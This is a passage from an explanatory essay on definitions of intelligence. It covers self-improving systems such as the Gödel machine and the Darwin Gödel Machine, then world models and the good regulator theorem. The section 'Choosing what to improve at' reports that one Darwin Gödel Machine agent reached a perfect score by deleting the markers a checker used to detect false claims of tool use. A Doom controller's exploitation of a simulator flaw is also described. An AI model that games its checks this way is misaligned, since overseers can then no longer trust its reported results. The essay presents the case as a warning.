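| Learning method or code | OaK, learning its step sizes (proposed) | The rule for learning step sizes |
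| Objective | OaK, in part, by setting its own sub-problems | The reward that the sub-problems serve |

Samuel's program reached the second level by 1959. Most machine learning since then has worked on the first two levels, usually in a training phase that people start and stop. The third level attracts the most interest because a system that improves its way of improving might improve faster and faster.

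### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber describes an ideal self-improving program, which can rewrite any part of its own code but does so only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

The machine starts with software for whatever task it has. It also has a set of axioms, which describe its hardware, its own code and what it knows about its environment. According to *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's essay on the history of AI, the axioms include a utility function, which can be any measure of success that the user chooses. Another part of the software, the proof searcher, systematically generates pairs, each made up of a possible new program and a possible proof. The machine switches to a new program when it finds a valid proof that

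expected utility of switching now > expected utility of carrying on

Keeping the current program includes continuing to search for better rewrites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected total reward is 100 under the current program and 110 after a rewrite. If the machine could raise this to 130 by searching for another hour, it should not switch yet, and there will be no valid proof that it should. This is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. The machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one, because the proof already accounts for the larger one. The machine can even replace its proof searcher if it can prove that this would help.

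The guarantee depends on the axioms being correct, and it covers only changes that the machine can prove are improvements, of which there are hardly any in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a programming agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool might help the agent or confuse it, depending on how the underlying model was trained and what the task is. Nobody could prove in advance which will happen, but anyone can find out by testing the agent with the tool.

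### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent's job is to fix and write software, and because the agent is itself software, it can also work on itself. Each round has these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.
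2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code.
5. An agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The agents were tested on two benchmarks, SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in Python software, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on one of the benchmarks, the best agents were much better than the first. On SWE-bench, the original agent solved 20% of tasks and its best descendant solved 50%. The best agents could view and edit parts of a file rather than the whole, and they made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

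| Benchmark and conditions | First agent | Best descendant |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, descendant developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, descendant developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

Models had probably seen some of SWE-bench in training, but that can't explain the gain, because the first agent and its descendant used the same model. The improvements also worked with models that weren't used to find them. The exact figures still warrant some caution, because the best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks the system used for selection but only 30.7% on the whole benchmark. One would expect such a drop when a system keeps whatever happens to do well on a small sample.

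Two control runs tested which parts of the design mattered. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, even after better agents existed. Scores rose early and then levelled off, which is the best evidence here that self-improvement did something ordinary search would not. The other run had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so a bad change made later progress harder. The full system could recover from bad changes, and the line that led to its best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents.

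The Darwin Gödel Machine works at the third level but not the first, since it improved only its harness and never changed the weights of its language model. It also couldn't change the rules for choosing parent agents and keeping the archive, or the benchmarks that defined success. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. This is plausible for coding, but it would not hold for a skill such as medicine.

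Later systems have relaxed some of these limits, though people still decide what counts as better performance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, since an agent that codes well may have descendants that perform poorly. Hyperagents, from 2026, goes furthest. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, and it has improved performance in more than one domain.

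### When the weights stay fixed

Most people use models with fixed weights, which change much less than this. Sutton finds it strange that anyone expects expertise from something that "doesn't learn at all anymore". But a released model can still adapt by picking up a new rule from a conversation through in-context learning, and many assistants save notes that they read in later sessions. An agent can go further and change its own software. Live-SWE-Agent, another system in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, writes and revises its own tools while working on a task.

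Javed accepts that context can hold some of what a system learns, but he thinks the weights must change as well. Sutton's reason is that forming new concepts took extensive changes to the weights during training, and he sees no reason why that should happen only once. A note in the context can record that a customer prefers short answers, but it is harder to see how a note could teach a model to see things in a new way, as radiologists learn to do over years of looking at scans.

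Some systems do change their weights while in use, as NVARC's solver did with the ARC puzzles. The coding company Cursor updates two of its models based on how people use them. Javed points out, though, that it pools data from many users before each update, so one person can't teach the model something specific. Pooling also helps prevent forgetting, because updating a whole model on a single example tends to damage what it has already learned.

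In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT let a language model decide what to train on. Their system, SEAL, read a passage, wrote out its implications and trained on what it had written. It then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL got 47% right, compared with 33.5% for a model trained on the passages alone. But after a series of such updates, it did worse on the earlier passages, which is the forgetting that Sutton hopes to prevent.

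Whether these cases are self-optimisation depends on who makes the change and how long it lasts. SEAL and NVARC's solver qualify at the level of parameters, and Live-SWE-Agent qualifies at the level of code. SEAL also partly qualifies at the level of method, because it chose its own training material. Saved notes qualify modestly if the system writes them and they change what it considers later. In-context learning changes a model's criteria only until the session ends, so it is adaptation in Wang's sense but a weak kind of self-optimisation. Cursor's models are a doubtful case, because the company runs the updates and the models only supply the data.

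### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies now use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that this had not significantly sped up its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

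Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later, by which time the company had released three more Gemini 4 models. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He did not claim that the process runs on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

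Both statements could be true. The later models may have benefited more than Argon. AI could also be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before, if each advance is now harder to make and AI does the extra work. The October finding is the stronger evidence because it rests on a measured trend, while the November remark came from an executive who was describing his own products and gave no figure for the size of the effect.

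It is also unclear what has improved itself when an old Gemini model helps to train a new one. The old model stays the same. The laboratory, including its researchers, improves, but laboratories improved their methods long before they had AI.

### Thermostats, evolution and finished experts

A self-tuning thermostat learns how long a house takes to warm up and switches the heating on earlier or later as a result. It uses experience to adjust one of its own parameters and do better on an objective, so it is intelligent if intelligence is only the capacity to improve oneself. One could accept this and say that the thermostat has very little intelligence. Wang would more likely say that it has none, because it is not open to new tasks. That reply works, but it excludes the thermostat because it can't take on new tasks, and its ability to improve itself makes no difference.

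Natural selection is a harder case, since it has produced eyes, wings and brains. Wang excludes it because mutations do not depend on experience, and later events only determine which ones survive. An intelligent system, by contrast, changes in response to its experience during its own lifetime. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls between natural selection and this kind of system. Its archive works like selection, but each agent uses records of its own failures to choose what to change.

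Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, adds that crystals and hurricanes build and maintain order without being intelligent. He counts structure as intelligence only if it helps a system predict or control what matters to it. In his simplest example, an agent sees two bits, but only one determines the right action. An agent that learns this rule stores one useful bit. Another memorises all four combinations and stores two bits, only one of which is useful. Both act perfectly in training, but the memoriser has to do 50% more work to learn. When Djordjevic added more irrelevant bits, the rule learner succeeded in every test environment, while the memoriser succeeded in 54%.

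An expert who has stopped improving is the most damaging example for this view. A chess grandmaster at the end of a career may learn nothing new and still play far more intelligently than an eager beginner. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, argues for giving success at tasks slightly more weight, partly because that is closer to how people speak of human experts. Djordjevic handles the problem by measuring separately what a system has learned and how efficiently it is learning:

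learning efficiency = gain in useful structure / energy spent

A trained system that has stopped learning has a learning efficiency of zero. Djordjevic says its intelligence is not zero, however, because it still has the structure and can use it in many environments.

Wang could reply that a grandmaster still adapts to each opponent, and that people are a misleading guide to machines. He points out that people have fairly similar innate abilities, so a person who solves problems well has usually learned well. Good performance is therefore evidence of learning ability in people but, as Chollet also argues, not in machines.

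After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, compared with 104 before the operation. He could still follow a conversation and reason about what was in front of him, and he could learn some physical skills without remembering that he had practised them. Few people would say that he had lost his intelligence, though he had lost something important. His case counts against making lasting new knowledge a condition of intelligence, as Sutton seems to. It counts much less against Wang's view, since Molaison went on adapting from one minute to the next. One can defend the intelligence of a language model with fixed weights in a similar way.

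### Choosing what to improve at

Every system here improved at an objective that people had chosen, but a system can get better at an objective that isn't worth pursuing. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as safety, repeated self-improvement could make the omission worse. They saw a small example in a side experiment, where they asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect false claims.

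That agent was good at raising its score but showed no sign of taking the score's purpose into account. A person who did the same at work would seem clever but also foolish or dishonest. Defenders of the view can answer that the failing is one of wisdom or morality, not intelligence, and that an intelligent system, like an intelligent person, may have a bad objective.

It is also hard to see how a system could choose its objective from scratch, because it would need some standard for comparing objectives, and that standard would then be its real objective. A Gödel machine could replace its utility function only if the change scored better under the existing one, so a machine whose function rewards winning at chess has no reason to adopt one that rewards beautiful games. People can revise their aims because they have several that conflict. Someone may give up a career for the sake of a family.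 Making that choice takes more than a capacity to improve, because the person has to foresee what a life spent on each aim would be like.

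## The view that intelligence is modelling the world

The last of the five views is that intelligence mainly consists of predicting the results of a choice before making it. A system needs a world model to do this, and a good one lets it judge actions it has never tried. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio, three of the best-known AI researchers, all think that a truly smart AI system will need a world model.

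### From Craik to the free-energy principle

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of the outside world in its head. It could try out several actions on the model and pick the best before acting. Quanta Magazine gives the example of people knowing not to step in front of a moving train without having to try it. Craik thought that nerves and calculating machines could both imitate outside events, so his idea applied to machines from the start.

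Early AI programs had models that people wrote by hand. SHRDLU, from the late 1960s, could answer whether a pyramid can support a block because its programmer had given it a small model of blocks on a table. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that AI has used world models since the 1950s and that several branches depend on them entirely. Even Deep Blue had one for chess, since it could use the rules to work out what position each move would lead to.

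Predictive processing, a more recent theory of the brain, gives prediction a larger role. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the input differs. Chen gives the example of a student who has just moved house and allows 30 minutes to walk to class. After 20 minutes the student is only halfway there, predicts being late, and starts to run.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston turned a similar idea into a general principle, which says that living things act and perceive so as to keep a quantity called free energy low:

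free energy = surprise + error in the current guess

Surprise is −log₂ of the probability of an observation, so less likely observations are more surprising. The error is zero when the guess about the cause exactly matches the result of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities.

Suppose you hear a crash in the kitchen at night. Beforehand, you thought it 90% likely that only the cat was there and 10% likely that there was a burglar. The probability of a crash is 0.2 with the cat and 0.6 with a burglar, so the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. The surprise is −log₂ 0.24, or about 2.06 bits. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a burglar is now 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%. The free energy is about 2.16 bits if you keep your estimate at 10%, and it falls to 2.06 bits if you raise it to 25%. It then equals the surprise, so changing your estimate again can't reduce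 it further, but you can make future crashes rarer by shutting the cat out of the kitchen. Friston's principle describes both perception (updating your estimate) and action (shutting the cat out) as ways to reduce free energy.

Critics objected that the best way to avoid surprise would be to sit in a dark, silent room. Friston and others replied in 2012 that animals expect to eat and to stay warm, so a dark room would soon surprise them. The reply works, but it treats wanting food as predicting that one will have it, which makes it harder to test whether prediction alone explains what animals do.

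### Planning with a model

Engineers usually keep predictions and wants apart. The world model predicts what will happen, and a separate function scores how good that would be. A system that plans in this way repeats five steps:

1. It encodes the situation, turning an image or a loan file into a compact description.
2. It predicts what would follow from each candidate action.
3. It scores the predicted outcomes.
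4. It takes the first action of the best plan.
5. It compares the result with the prediction and corrects the model.

The simulator in the loan example could use these steps to choose an interest rate. Suppose a borrower wants $10,000 for a year, and the lender can charge 15% or 9%. The borrower will make the first year's payments at either rate, so the lender earns $1,500 at 15% and $900 at 9%. A program that looks only one year ahead will charge 15%.

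A program that looks two years ahead also predicts the state of the borrower's finances when the year ends. They will be sound with a probability of 0.4 at the high rate and 0.9 at the low rate. The lender can then lend again or stop. Lending again to a sound borrower earns an expected $2,000, while lending again to one in trouble loses an expected $3,000, so in that case the lender would stop and earn nothing more. The expected totals are

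15%: 1,500 + 0.4 × 2,000 + 0.6 × 0 = $2,300

9%: 900 + 0.9 × 2,000 + 0.1 × 0 = $2,700

The low rate is better, although it looked worse at first. Suppose the estimate of 0.9 came from ten similar borrowers, nine of whom ended the year in good shape, and this borrower ends it in trouble. The program corrects its estimate to 9/11, or about 0.82, which reduces the value of the low rate to about $2,540. It would switch to the high rate if the estimate fell below 0.7. The quality of a plan therefore depends on the accuracy of the model, and a lender whose model overestimated the value of the low rate would lose money by planning ahead.

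Errors also build up over long plans. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets twenty steps in a row right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A robot therefore usually carries out only the first action of its plan, looks again and makes a new plan. Engineers call this model predictive control (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*).

### Practising inside a simulator

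A system can also practise inside a world model. Fortune (2026) traces many of today's efforts to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, the designer of the Gödel machine. In one experiment, they recorded a program playing at random in a version of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs. One network learned to compress each image into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict the next list from the current one and the player's action. A small controller then practised entirely inside this learned simulator before playing the real game.

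At first the controller learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator by moving in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It survived about 2,090 time steps in the simulator but only about 190 in the real game, no better than random play. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the simulator's predictions more random so that the controller could not rely on such flaws. It then survived about 1,090 steps in the real game, well above the 750 that counted as solving it.

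Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in September 2025, applies the same idea to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. It learned a model of the game from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised only inside that model. Finding a diamond can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and every game starts in a new random world. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the tool for mining diamonds, in 29% of its attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%. The recordings were demonstrations of a kind, although 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese account of the field, says that Dreamer 4 needed none. An earlier version, Dreamer 3, learned without demonstrations by playing the real game.

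Hafner told the same publication's source that this method will solve the core problem of robotics, and that only data, computing power and large-scale deployment are missing. Dreamer 4 shows that a system can improve at a long task without interacting with the real environment, which matters for robots because they break things while they learn. But its success was modest, as it obtained a diamond in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. Folding laundry is also harder to simulate than blocks because it involves contact between soft objects.

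### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun thinks it is a mistake to predict every pixel. Someone who imagines a glass falling off a table expects it to break, but doesn't work out where each splinter will land. In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a compact description of what will happen instead of an image. Training hides part of a video and reduces

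error = distance between *P*(*E*(visible part)) and *E*(hidden part)

The encoder *E* turns each part into a list of numbers, called features, and the predictor *P* estimates the features of the hidden part. The formula doesn't reward the system for predicting the splinters correctly, so the encoder can leave them out.

The encoder could also leave everything out by giving every video the same features. The predictor would then always be right, but the features would contain no information about the videos. Zhu calls this representation collapse. Some versions of JEPA avoid it by computing the hidden part's features with a slowly changing copy of the encoder. LeWorldModel, a newer version, pushes the features of different inputs to spread out in a bell-shaped pattern, which an encoder can't produce if it gives every input the same features.

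Meta, where LeCun then worked, released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. Meta trained the model on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot arm recordings, from which it learned to predict the effects of an arm's movements. Researchers gave it a picture of the desired result, and it searched for movements whose predicted result had features closest to the picture's. In laboratories where it had not been trained, it picked up objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. Choosing each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a model that predicted images.

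These were short tasks on a table, and 蒋 notes that V-JEPA 2 has not clearly shown that its features are rich enough for planning in an open environment. Randall Balestriero, who has worked on JEPA with LeCun, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the features a system has kept are useful. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 gave theoretical support to JEPA's training target but found that current models were still brittle. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne* (2026) explains that LeCun and Balestriero reported in October that a small, well-trained model had formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That supports LeCun's claim that size isn't everything, but a model with a better picture of the world won't necessarily make better decisions.

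Hafner doubts that a system should compress the world so heavily. He also notes that Dreamer 4 learns to reproduce pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space, as a JEPA does. The two designs therefore differ more in what training rewards than in how they predict. Reproducing pixels protects against collapse, because an encoder that threw everything away could not rebuild the image. But it also makes the system model minor details such as splinters. Neither side has yet shown that its choice leads to better planning in general.

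LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, to found AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion. At a conference in July 2026, he said he left because he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He described his plans for the company in an October interview with Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

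### Worlds to walk through

Other systems generate a world that a person or an AI agent can explore. Google DeepMind's first Genie, from 2024, learned to do this from videos of games, without any record of which buttons the players had pressed. It compared successive frames and sorted the changes between them into eight kinds, such as the character moving right or jumping. It then learned to predict the next frame from the previous frames and the kind of change. A user could choose one of the eight kinds of change at each step and so play a game that nobody had programmed.

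Genie 3, which followed in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene, such as a snowy mountain at dusk. The user can walk around in it for a few minutes and make it rain. Google DeepMind has also had one of its AI agents pursue goals in these scenes, because they could give agents endless places to practise.

The main difficulty is keeping the modelled world consistent. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a generated video in which a dog runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, and the love seat then becomes a sofa. The generator predicted what would look plausible next without keeping track of what was there. Genie 3 can remember things that are out of view for about a minute, much longer than earlier systems could, but still too short for work that takes a day.

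World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, builds three-dimensional scenes. Its latest model, Atlas, was released to users on 12 November 2026. It produces one frame at a time from all the frames before it, whether a camera took them or Atlas generated them. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model can reconstruct a real place from a few photographs, or produce up to a minute of video that follows an exact camera path. Atlas is good at showing how a room looks from another angle, which is useful to a robot, but predicting what will happen if the robot pulls out the bottom book in a pile is a different skill.

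The chip maker AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). Under the agreement, its cofounder Fei-Fei Li becomes AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president (World Labs, 2026). World Labs now describes itself as part of AMD and plans to release the code and weights of Atlas in early 2027. Some of the researchers behind Genie have left Google DeepMind to found a company, Emulate, which was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*).

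### What counts as a world model

People use "world model" for all of these systems, and Zhu finds the term surprisingly ambiguous. Zhu's own definition is broad. It covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or changes that helps a system understand, predict or decide. The systems that fall under it, or close to it, differ in what they predict and from what:

| Kind of system | What it starts from | What it predicts | Example |
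|---|---|---|---|
| Passive predictor | Past observations | Next observation | Video generator |
| Action-conditioned model | Past observations and an action | Next observation | Genie 3 |
| Latent model | Features of the present and an action | Next features | V-JEPA 2's robot version |
| World-action model | Past observations and a task | Next observation and action together | DreamZero, a robot model |
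| Policy | Past observations and a task | Next action | Robot trained to imitate people |

The difference between the first two rows matters most for planning. Suppose that 90% of drivers in a set of traffic videos brake at a yellow light and never crash, while 10% speed up and a fifth of those crash. A passive predictor trained on the videos would estimate the risk of a crash at a yellow light as 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. But the risk when speeding up is 20%, and a self-driving car needs that figure to plan whether to speed up. The passive predictor averages over what drivers usually do, so its estimate can be accurate and still be dangerous to use for planning.

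The last row uses the term most loosely. A policy only chooses actions, but it arguably must contain some knowledge of the world to choose them well. Zhu describes a robot system, Fast-WAM, that learned to predict both future video frames and actions. When researchers let it choose actions without generating the frames, it did about as well as systems that generated both. Learning to predict may therefore help a robot even if it never uses the predictions to plan, which doesn't fit Craik's picture of trying out actions in one's head.

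蒋 uses a strict definition, under which a true world model sits inside an agent and lets it foresee the results of its decisions. Dreamer 4 has one by that standard, but Marble, World Labs' earlier product, generates 3D video, and Genie 3 is a game simulator. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that the term now stands for everything current AI lacks. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, adds that people don't have just one world model either, but switch between many depending on the task.

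This view of intelligence works better with a narrow sense of "world model" than a broad one. If every competent policy counts as a world model, then the claim that intelligence requires a world model means little more than that it requires competence. The claim is interesting, and could be false, if it means that an intelligent system can predict the effects of its own actions. Even then, accuracy is an imperfect measure of the model's quality because, as Zhu points out, a small error about something the agent will do can matter more than a large one about something it will never encounter.

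### Definitions based on prediction

Prediction alone is a poor definition of intelligence. Two people may both expect rain, but only one takes an umbrella, and a weather-forecasting system predicts rain better than either. Chen therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which says that an intelligent system must predict accurately and benefit from its predictions. Djordjevic agrees that prediction is necessary but not sufficient, since a system might track irrelevant fluctuations perfectly.

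Chen calls the second part gainability and divides it into the ability to think of possible actions and the ability to judge how good each outcome would be. The first ability helps because, for example, a student who finds ten solutions to a mathematical problem is more likely to find an elegant one than a student who finds two. The gain can go to someone other than the system itself, as when a parent works hard for their children.

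The hypothesis also covers two kinds of prediction. What Chen calls reactive prediction relies on recognising a pattern, as when someone with no time to reason predicts a collision and jumps out of the way of a truck. Spontaneous prediction needs no outside trigger and uses reasoning to work out what would happen, as when someone plans a trip and revises the plan after looking at a map. Chen thinks AI systems are mostly capable of the reactive kind. That is true of a program that labels photographs, but it is hard to say the same of an AI agent that writes a plan, tests its own code and changes the plan when the test fails.

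Some of Chen's examples raise problems for the definition. The definition requires accurate prediction, but Chen says that someone who predicts badly can still be highly intelligent if they think of many possible actions. And if jumping out of the way counts as prediction, almost any skilled behaviour might. The lender's rulebook excludes people who would probably default, but it would be odd to say that it predicts anything.

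In his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas defines intelligence more broadly, as the ability to model, predict and influence one's own future. On his account, intelligence begins with life, because a living thing has to anticipate what will keep it alive. A bacterium, for example, swims towards food by comparing the concentration of a chemical now with the concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium keeps going, which brings it closer to food as long as the trend continues.

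Agüera y Arcas also thinks that intelligence grows when predictors have to deal with one another. Animals that live in a group must predict one another's behaviour, so each gains from having a better model. Groups can then become more intelligent than their members, as a body is more intelligent than a cell. He sees no deep difference between this kind of prediction and a language model's prediction of the next word.

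Chen considers it counterintuitive to call bacteria intelligent and excludes them by requiring the ability to evaluate one's own state, whereas Agüera y Arcas accepts them as a minimal case. His account makes it easier to explain how intelligence could have evolved gradually. But it needs some way to measure degrees of intelligence to be useful for machines, since a thermostat that learns when to switch on the heating also models, predicts and influences what happens to it.

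### The world as its own best model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected world models altogether in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Robots of the time typically built a detailed internal model from their sensors, planned with it and then moved. They were slow, and the model was often out of date before the robot acted. Brooks wrote that explicit representations "simply get in the way", and argued that the world is its own best model because a robot can check it whenever it needs to know something.

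His own robots had layers of simple behaviours that ran at the same time. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one made it head for distant places. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. After Herbert lined itself up with a can, its arm detected that the wheels had stopped and started to reach, and its hand closed when something came between the fingers. No part of the program signalled to the arm that a can was there.

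Brooks also argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that could move about and react well, and comparatively little time to get from there to people who write and play chess. He concluded that acting in the world was the hard part and that reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could act. Suwandi, in *No World Model, No General AI*, adds that the success of model-free agents has since strengthened Brooks's case.

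The usual reply is that his robots did very little planning. In a response published the same year, *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that looking at the world is enough only when what one can see determines what to do. It doesn't help with things out of sight, with what other people are about to do, or with taking precautions. Herbert could find a can by looking, but a lender can't tell from looking at a borrower how next year would go at a different interest rate.

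The robot vacuum cleaners made by iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, show that a machine can do useful work without a model of the world, as he argued, but can do it better with one. The first Roomba, released in 2002, had no map and bounced around the room using simple behaviours, and it sold very well. In 2015 the company added a Roomba that built a map, so that it could clean in straight lines and remember where it had been.

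Designers of planning systems have also adopted part of Brooks's advice. A robot that observes the world again after each action, before planning the next, uses the world to correct its model. Model-free agents are harder to fit into the reply, because some behave as if they plan ahead although nobody gave them a model. They are evidence for Brooks only if they did not learn a model during training, and a mathematical proof suggests that the most capable ones must have learned one.

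## Whether a generally capable agent must have a world model

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves much less than it claims, which is that controlling a complicated system well requires modelling it. Conant and Ashby thought neurologists could learn from the proof what the brain must do, and the paper's title became a slogan. A theorem from 2025 comes closer to proving the claim, though it makes strong assumptions about the agent and its environment.

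### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's regulator could be an airport control tower, say, or a hunter aiming at a pheasant. The rest of the system is in some state, the regulator makes a response, and the two together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby counted the regulator as successful if the entropy of the outcomes was as low as possible:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum covers all possible outcomes, and *p* is the probability of each. Entropy is zero if the same thing always happens, and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

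All of the best regulator's responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome. If they led to different outcomes, one could lower the entropy of the outcomes by making the more common outcome even more common, so the regulator wouldn't be the best. Since any of those responses would do equally well, the simplest of the best regulators has a single fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby called this pairing of states with responses a model of the system.

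The regulator is a model in a very weak sense, because it doesn't have to respond differently to different states. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the "model" can be a policy that does the same thing in every state. A comment on John Wentworth's blog post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. Suppose the streets are always dirty if the city does nothing, and clean on a random half of days if it sends out a crew. Sending the crew raises the entropy of the streets' condition from 0 to 1 bit, so the best regulator, judged by low entropy, does nothing.

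Another commenter replied that "good" here only means good at keeping outcomes regular. That is fair to Conant and Ashby, who stated their definition, but a regulator that never looks at the streets doesn't have a model of them in any useful sense. "Every" in the title is also wrong, because Conant and Ashby admitted that some equally successful regulators are not models, and called those unnecessarily complex. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* says that their paper makes misleading claims and never clearly states what it shows.

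Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) tried to rescue the idea in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. This does apply to every regulator, including a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. But the observer supplies the interpretation, so a different observer might attribute different beliefs, and the beliefs may be trivial.

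Wentworth's repair changes the task so that the regulator receives some information, stores a summary of it, and only later finds out which problem it has to solve. The regulator is like a student revising for an exam. If any difference in the subject could change the best answer to some question, the student has to remember everything the books reveal about the subject. On this account, an agent needs a detailed model because of the variety of things it may have to do. Richens and colleagues' theorem relies on variety in the same way.

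### What the 2025 theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove that an agent with a wide enough range of goals must have a world model, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other, though this may take many steps. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, *P*. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a limit on their error. An agent with such estimates could simulate the environment step by step.

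A goal is a series of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and the goal's depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps that might go wrong, or find an engineer and report the fault. It succeeds if it does either, so it has to judge which is more likely to work.

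The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal with a depth of up to *n*, it must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − *d*) × best possible chance

where *d* is its failure rate. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and *d* is 0.25, this one must succeed at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, but they assume nothing about how people built or trained it.

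### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof works by offering the agent choices that depend on one probability and watching what it does. Suppose a robot is in a building with a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. An outsider who doesn't know this figure can ask the robot to do either of two things:

- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times
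- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times

The robot's first press shows which it has chosen. The outsider repeats the question with larger and larger values of *k*.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Perfect robot presses | Robot with *d* = 0.5 presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue | Either |
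| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red | Either |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red | Red |

A perfect robot switches from blue to red at *k* = 3, and dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. The robot would switch at 3 for any true figure from about 0.26 to 0.35, so ten pushes give only a rough estimate. A hundred pushes would narrow the range to about 0.296 to 0.306.

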